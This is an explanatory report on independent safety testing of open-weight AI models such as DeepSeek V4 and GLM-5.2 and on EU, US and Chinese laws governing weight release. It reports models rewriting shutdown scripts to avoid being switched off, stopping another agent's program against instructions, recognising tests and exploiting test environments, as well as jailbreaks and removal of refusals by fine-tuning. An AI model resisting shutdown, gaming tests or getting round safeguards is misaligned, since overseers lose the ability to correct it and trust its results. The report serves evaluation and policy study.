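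The safeguards held up badly against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses and keeps trying until something works. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area with the 18.2-point gain, the model must still have scored well below its original level, since even the smallest drop was about 40 points.

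With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models tested, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. A company that tried the model through DeepSeek's API and then downloaded the weights would therefore get something noticeably less safe than what it had tried.

#### Shutdown scripts

In tests of shutdown resistance, a model working on a task typically learns that a short program, called a shutdown script, will switch it off, and it has enough access to the computer to change the script. DeepSeek's model rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

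The Chinese safety group Fangcun AI got a similar figure for a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model, when warned that it was about to be shut down, disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In another test, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

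Fangcun AI's explanation is that the model's drive to finish a task can override its caution. That seems more likely than a wish to survive, given how much a single instruction changed. The explanation is also useful to anyone running a downloaded copy, since adding an instruction is easy, but the instruction doesn't help against someone who wants the model to resist shutdown.

#### When a model recognises a test

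Concordia AI read its test logs for anything that might have distorted the results. It found that the model often recognised well-known tests as tests, particularly the Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance benchmarks, and advises caution about those results.

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. If that happened here, the real rate of shutdown resistance is above 40%. The real rate could also be lower, because a scenario that looks like a puzzle may lead the model to rewrite the script as the expected solution. Repeating the benchmark wouldn't show whether 40% is too high or too low. More realistic tests might, but they are harder to build, and a model can learn to detect those too. Fangcun AI had the same problem with V4.1-Flash-1017.

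Concordia AI also checked the logs for refusals in tests of ability, because an evaluator who counts a refused hacking task as a failure may underestimate the model. It looked for cheating as well, and found that the model showed some tendency to search for the answers directly or to exploit weaknesses in the test environment. Few such shortcuts were available, but Concordia AI thinks the behavior deserves watching.

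### Where the model would fall in DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek published its risk policy about a week after the assessment. V4 Pro 0813 would apparently have been in L1, the least restricted tier, in every risk area if DeepSeek had applied the policy to it. This is an inference from 刘's description of L1 as the tier for models whose ability in an area is below that of the strongest open-weight model, which matches Concordia AI's result in all five areas. However, Yicai Global reports that the tiers are for unreleased models, and this one had been out since August.

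In L1, the model would not have needed a red-line analysis or the ethics committee's approval. Its weak resistance to jailbreaks and the rewritten scripts would not have moved it into a stricter tier.

The inference depends on whether L1 means lower risk or lower ability. 程 describes it as lower risk, and a model with poor safeguards could be riskier than a more capable one with good safeguards. If DeepSeek interprets its own rule in terms of risk, V4 Pro 0813 might have belonged in a higher tier. Concordia AI warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities isn't necessarily safer to deploy.

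Judging a model by its ability makes sense if the worry is a skilled attacker, who can strip out the refusals anyway, so it hardly matters how firm they were. It makes less sense for an ordinary company that runs the model as an agent on its own servers, without guardrails, and expects it to stop when told. That company depends on how the model tends to behave. DeepSeek's evaluations also cover tendencies, so the usual assessment could pick up a model that resists shutdown, but the committee need not look at it if the result is L1.

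### Testing without the developer's consent

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted several such tests in the summer of 2026.

In one evaluation, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

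Anthropic wants the public to get those refusals, but they also stopped SaferAI, an outside evaluator, from finding out how good Claude Opus 4.7 is at hacking. SaferAI evidently lacked an unfiltered version like the one CAISI had for its comparison. It didn't need anyone to grant it special access to test GLM-5.2. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that a model's safeguards matter as much as its abilities, and that companies shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

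CAISI found that the same model, GLM-5.2, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten long tasks that involved building a working exploit and mentioned no criminal purpose. SaferAI's result is consistent with this if its tasks also left out the purpose. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what help it seeks, and an attacker can easily leave out the malicious purpose.

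CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, but far more than the American ones. None of the publicly known attacks hijacked it through instructions hidden in an email or document. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts to hijack it than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for hosted American models.

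Z.ai itself had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Without outside testers, the public would have had very little information about the model in these areas.

#### Checking what developers say about their models

Outsiders can also check the results that developers publish. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 against 60.7 for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. But CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two science and mathematics benchmarks, so it could rule out a mistake in its own set-up.

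NIST's CAISI found something similar when it tested DeepSeek V4. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests to suit a conclusion. On several tests that DeepSeek hadn't included in its own report, V4 did worse than DeepSeek's figures suggested. A developer that chooses its own benchmarks can give too favourable a picture without lying.

Private tests are especially useful when the evaluator can download the weights. When an evaluator sends questions through a developer's API, the developer can record them, and they may end up in later training data. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions.

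AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a compiled program functions, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Testing such models can also be cheap. At the developers' list prices, one long attempt at breaking into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Low prices let evaluators repeat a test many times, though attackers pay the same prices.

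Private firms also do this work. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular ran the model itself on tests that ranged from single technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the single problems, solving three that required several exploitation steps and a change of plan when its first approach failed.

Much academic safety research would be impossible without public weights. Dombrowski and colleagues needed the weights of Llama and Qwen models to measure how much danger the models' refusals concealed, and Jin and colleagues needed Qwen's to test whether they could move hazardous knowledge into a removable part of the model. But model size is becoming an obstacle. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, which few university departments have available.

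Outsiders can also test hosted models without the developer's consent, within limits. Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public API and took no money, free computing or special access from the company. FAR.AI, an American research group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stan reports that FAR.AI also called DeepSeek V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

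These tests are voluntary, so coverage is uneven. GLM-5.2 got so much attention because it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. A weaker model, or one of the thousands of derivatives with refusals removed, may get no outside testing.

### What an API cannot show

An evaluator with only API access sends requests and reads the answers. This is a fair test of a hosted service and the only way to test guardrails, which exist only in the hosted service. But it covers just one version of the model, and people who download the weights can make others.

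When Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails, the filters were off but the refusal training was still in the weights. The 40-to-65-point drops it found came from clever prompts alone. V4 Pro's weights are public, so Concordia AI could have downloaded the model, removed the refusals and tested the modified version. Its figures for dangerous ability may therefore be too low wherever the refusal training reduced the model's performance, although checking the logs for refusals should have caught some of these cases.

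Evaluators who use an API also can't be sure exactly what they are testing. The developer can change the model or its filters without telling anyone, so a different result in a later test may not prove the earlier one wrong. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2, and notes that tests through Z.ai's own API might have given different results, especially tests of safeguards. Because downloaded weights don't change, both sides can run the same ones again if Z.ai disputes a result.

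The weights might also help evaluators deal with test recognition. Researchers who have them can observe and alter a model's internal activity while it runs. They could try to suppress the activity that occurs when the model recognises a test, then see whether it still rewrites the shutdown script. This work is difficult and its results are uncertain, but nobody can attempt it through an ordinary API. AISI has a team that studies models' internal workings, and some of its work requires weights.

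### Testing the versions that people can make

An evaluator that has a model's weights may still test the model without altering them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

| Evaluation | Did the developer ask for it? | Access | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Yes, and paid for it | API | With and without guardrails |
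| Fangcun AI on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | No | Public API | As DeepSeek served it |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | No | Downloaded weights | Original weights |
| Fasano and colleagues on GLM-5.3 | No | Downloaded weights | Original weights, and a copy with most refusals removed |

Only Anthropic's team tested something close to what a serious attacker would use, but it did not train the model to do more harm. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab tried harmful fine-tuning, but only on their own models. An outside evaluation designed for open weights would combine these steps. Evaluators would test the original model, then test it after removing its refusals, and again after fine-tuning it on dangerous material. They would also test a compressed copy, because that is what most people can afford to run.

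Reporting the results separately would make them more useful. A hospital choosing a model to run as released needs the first result, while a government worried about a well-funded criminal group needs the third. Both could infer from a large difference between the first and second results that the safeguards are weak.

The results would still depend on the evaluators' skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a model's performance varies a lot with the prompts, the tools around it, the time it gets and its user's expertise. The guide recommends that evaluators report the limits of their tests along with the scores. For open-weight models, one of those limits is that results go out of date. The weights don't change after release, but people build better tools and find better attacks, so a model that failed at a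 task in August may manage it by December. Somebody has to test it again, and the developer may have lost interest in the old model by then.

Testing altered versions of a model is most useful before the weights are public, so the developer has to share them privately with evaluators. The weights could then leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did, and an evaluator that holds them needs security close to the developer's own. The risk is easier to accept when the developer already plans to publish the weights, because a leak would only bring the release forward. It is most serious when the evaluators conclude that nobody should publish the model, because a leak would make it public despite their findings.

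## What the law requires of developers that release weights

Most outside testing of open-weight models has been voluntary, and so were the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. California and the EU have since turned some of those promises into legal duties, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. China has had binding rules on AI services since 2023. None of these laws sets a level of dangerous ability above which a company may not publish a model's weights.

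| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same as California | Mainly companies that offer AI services to the public in China |
| What they must publish | A summary of the training content | A transparency report and, if large, a safety framework | The same as California | Labels on AI-generated content |
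| Compulsory outside evaluation | Not in the Act, but in the Code of Practice, with exceptions | No | No | A security assessment for services that can influence public opinion |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only | Depends on the law broken; regulators can suspend a service |
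| Open weights | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption | No special regime; the main duties attach to services |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since 2023, with later additions |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations that computers perform while training a model. Lawmakers use the total as a rough proxy for the model's ability because a developer can work it out before anyone tests the model.

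### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its duties fall on the provider, normally the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. Offering the model as a free download counts as putting it on the market. The duties apply regardless of where the provider is based or how much revenue it has.

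The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

The open-source exemption removes the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and distribute the model. People who build on such a model therefore already have much of what the documentation would contain. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because the weights don't show what was in the training data.

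Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its developer calls "open" doesn't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions if its licence allows only research or restricts users above a certain size. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify. Mistral's Devstral 2 licence probably doesn't, because it has a revenue limit. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 probably doesn't either, because it requires the largest cloud companies to pass a security review before using the model.

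The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", whatever their licence. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of this risk, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or losing control of an autonomous model. The category is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time and others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

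The exemption ends because openness addresses only the concern about transparency. Outsiders can examine a downloadable model more closely than a hosted one, but that doesn't make it less useful for building a weapon.

Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The duty to protect the model matters much less once the weights are public.

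The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments left the open-source exemption unchanged. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that they postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

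#### When altering a model makes a company its provider

Anyone can change a downloaded model, so the Act needs a rule for when responsibility passes to whoever changed it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original poses systemic risk and the company can't find out how much computing power was used to train it, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

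This test spares the thousands of small companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents, but it also leaves out the changes that have caused the most worry. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals. At ordinary rental prices, that buys roughly a thousandth of the 3.3 × 10^24 operations the test requires, so someone who did the same and posted the result would not become the altered model's provider. Other laws might apply to that person, but the duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks would stay with Z.ai, which has no control over the altered copy.

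### The Code of Practice and its outside evaluators

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's list at that time.

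Article 55 of the Act would let a company do all the testing itself, but the Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model as well. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

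After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, publishing the weights is one way to give access, so developers of open-weight models can meet part of this duty by releasing them.

Signatories to the Code do not have to follow its rules on protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. Each stronger open-weight release therefore exempts more models, so the baseline moves as it does in DeepSeek's tiers.

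Signatories must also write a safety framework. They give the full document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but have to publish only a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. The judgement that Mistral had no full framework by June 2026 is therefore uncertain. Mistral had published none, but as a signatory it should have one if any of its models crosses the systemic-risk threshold.

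DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 looks much like a document written for the Code. It is called a summary of a "systemic risk" policy, compares new models with reference models, and provides for a safety margin. Its four areas of risk match the four that every signatory to the Code must examine. European law may have influenced DeepSeek's new rules more than any Chinese regulation did, though the match isn't proof, because the July framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory covers similar ground.

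### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models for the first year, until 2 August 2026. As 高 explains, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models before they are released.

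The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would not remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. For these models, the Commission's power to evaluate a model before release is more useful, provided it knows about the release and acts in time.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. The AI Office called the requests "simple", which Mätzler thinks understated them.

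Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. By October the Commission was facing wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

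The Act's transparency rules also took effect on 2 August. Companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The requirement also covers open-source systems, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model themselves can leave out the marking software.

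### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains no exemption for open weights. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers publishing weights.

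How much a developer must do depends on its revenue. If the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company defines its capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any.

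A smaller frontier developer has to publish a much shorter report, which doesn't have to include information about whether the model is dangerous. The report gives the company's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use.

The law penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise is enforceable while it remains in the framework. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to an outside audit before every release has more ways to violate its framework than one that says it will "consider" outside views. A company may rewrite its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

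Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

#### What counts as a catastrophic risk or an incident

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

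A developer can leave out the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Many claims of low marginal risk compare a new model with existing open-weight models, and the exception doesn't cover that comparison. A developer can't use the exception, for example, to argue that its weights add no risk because Kimi K3.1 Pro already gives the same answers.

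The rules on reporting incidents fit open weights less well. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to the weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that leads to death or injury. A developer that published the weights under the MIT licence has authorised both access and changes. It would still have to report a catastrophe that its model caused, but it may never find out that an attacker used its model.

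#### New York's version, and an audit rule in Illinois

New York's Governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the thresholds in California's law and repeats many of that law's duties almost word for word. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

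The main differences are in how closely the state supervises developers. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Large developers must register with the state, name their main owners and share the cost of supervision. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. The supervising office can also add reporting rules, which could matter more than anything now in the Act.

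The Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. On its face, this would include a model that a company in Manhattan downloads and runs, even if the developer has never sold anything in the state. A court might not hold a foreign developer to the law on that basis.

New York opened its registration site on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) adds that a new research centre at SUNY Binghamton, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. The RAISE Act doesn't oblige developers of hosted models to give the centre special access. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act a week after the site opened.

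Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an independent audit. Under a law its Governor signed in July 2026, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's rules for auditing frontier AI developers. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce because few accountants or AI safety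 researchers know both auditing and AI safety.

### Binding rules and guidance in China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Providers are responsible for keeping prohibited content, including political material, violence and fraud, out of the answers. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

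The measures don't apply to an organisation that develops a model but offers no service to the public in China. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are covered because they offer the public a chatbot or API. Posting weights abroad doesn't by itself trigger registration. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI risk monitoring and ethics in general terms and sets no conditions for releasing weights.

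Trial measures that took effect in December 2023 separately require companies that do ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up a science and technology ethics committee. The committee must have at least seven members, with a chair and one or more vice-chairs. Some work, including the development of models able to mobilise public opinion, also needs a second review by outside experts.

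DeepSeek's committee follows this pattern closely, with the same name, the same minimum of seven members, a chair and two vice-chairs. DeepSeek therefore probably built on a committee it was already required to have, so the committee's existence is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes the release of weights. But DeepSeek has given the committee a new job, since the 2023 measures don't require an ethics committee to approve the publication of weights or to compare a model with a red line.

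The measures also require the committee to include members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's summary lists only members from its own teams. If that list is complete, the committee is less independent than the measures require.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, is not legally binding, and neither are other recommendations from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Tse and colleagues cite the committee's advice that developers and open-source communities should work together on clearer rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security responsibilities. Such advice can later become part of binding standards. The reviewers of the AI Safety Index had good reason to be dissatisfied when Chinese companies pointed to government rules instead of a framework of their own, because the current binding rules cover content much more than weapons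 or loss of control.

### One release under all these laws

Suppose a company in Singapore with annual revenue of €80 million trains a model and publishes the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The company has no office in the EU or the United States and runs no service in China. The model uses 120 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 150 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 120 billion × 150 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. This exceeds both the European and American thresholds.

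**In the EU**, the company has all the duties of a provider of a systemic-risk model, whatever its revenue, and the open-source exemption doesn't apply. It must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, produce the documentation and the training summary, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It has to arrange outside evaluation only if it signs the Code or chooses such evaluation as its way of complying.

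The company's maximum fine is €15 million, nearly a fifth of its turnover. The maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, which for this company would be only €2.4 million. Relative to its size, the company faces a much larger penalty than Google does.

Collecting a fine from a company outside the EU would be hard. The AI Office can write to the company's representative, if the company has appointed one, but courts in many countries won't enforce another government's fines. The office has more power over businesses in the EU. It could restrict the model there, and European companies might drop the model to avoid legal trouble.

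The company could instead write a licence that clearly excludes the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that built the model into a product for the European market would then take on the provider's duties, which few businesses could meet for a model they didn't train.

In California, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must produce the short report, report critical incidents within 15 days and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General couldn't fine it under SB 53 for breaching these duties. In New York, its duties will be almost the same from January, except that it will have 72 hours to report an incident. It won't have to register there. Illinois will add nothing significant, because its audit requirement also applies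 only to large developers.

**In China**, the company has no duties under the measures on generative AI services, because it offers no such services there. If it launched a public chatbot there, it would have to comply, and the authorities could have the chatbot blocked if it didn't.

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU requires this company to examine whether its model is dangerous, and the EU would struggle to punish it for refusing. California's legislature anticipated part of this gap, noting in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

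The result would change if a large company bought the developer, because the $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates' revenue. This could matter for DeepSeek, which has the same controlling owner as the hedge fund High-Flyer. But American enforcement would still depend on the developer having assets or business in the state. Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI have substantial assets and business there, so the state laws most affect companies that already have frameworks.

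### Proposals in Congress

There is no comparable federal law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describe it as voluntary. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on open weights would depend on the regulator intervening before publication. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is the last point at which the government can stop the weights from spreading. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers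 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability extended to downloaded copies, developers could have to pay for the behaviour of systems they cannot monitor or switch off, and many would probably stop publishing weights. None of the three proposals could stop a developer in China from publishing weights.

### The case for a safe harbour

Some people want the law to encourage open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that developers who want a model they can run themselves now tend to choose a Chinese one. American companies release weights too irregularly for anyone to plan a product around the next release. The leading companies keep even their older models private, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one.

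Those same companies want to work together against theft and distillation, so they are asking Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may cooperate. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company using this protection, called a safe harbour, be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Many hosts could then offer the same American model, and competition among them would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

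Unlike a liability shield, which would protect a developer from lawsuits if somebody misused its weights, the antitrust version would not change an injured person's right to sue. It would also require developers to get an outside evaluation before releasing weights, which neither California nor New York does.

The objection is that a schedule creates pressure to release. An evaluator who found a problem in the week before a promised date would delay a product that other businesses had planned for, and a developer that kept missing dates could lose its legal protection. Passing the tests would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because tests give only a lower bound on what people can do with altered weights.

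The safe harbour could also harm competition. It would let the largest developers cooperate in ways that the law now restricts, and they could use meetings about security to discuss other things. The weights they gave in return might be too old to compete with any of their products.

The proposal would be safer if a failed evaluation suspended the schedule without penalty, and if evaluators could test versions with refusals removed. Developers would then sometimes miss their scheduled dates, and businesses would lose some of the predictability that the trade was supposed to give them.
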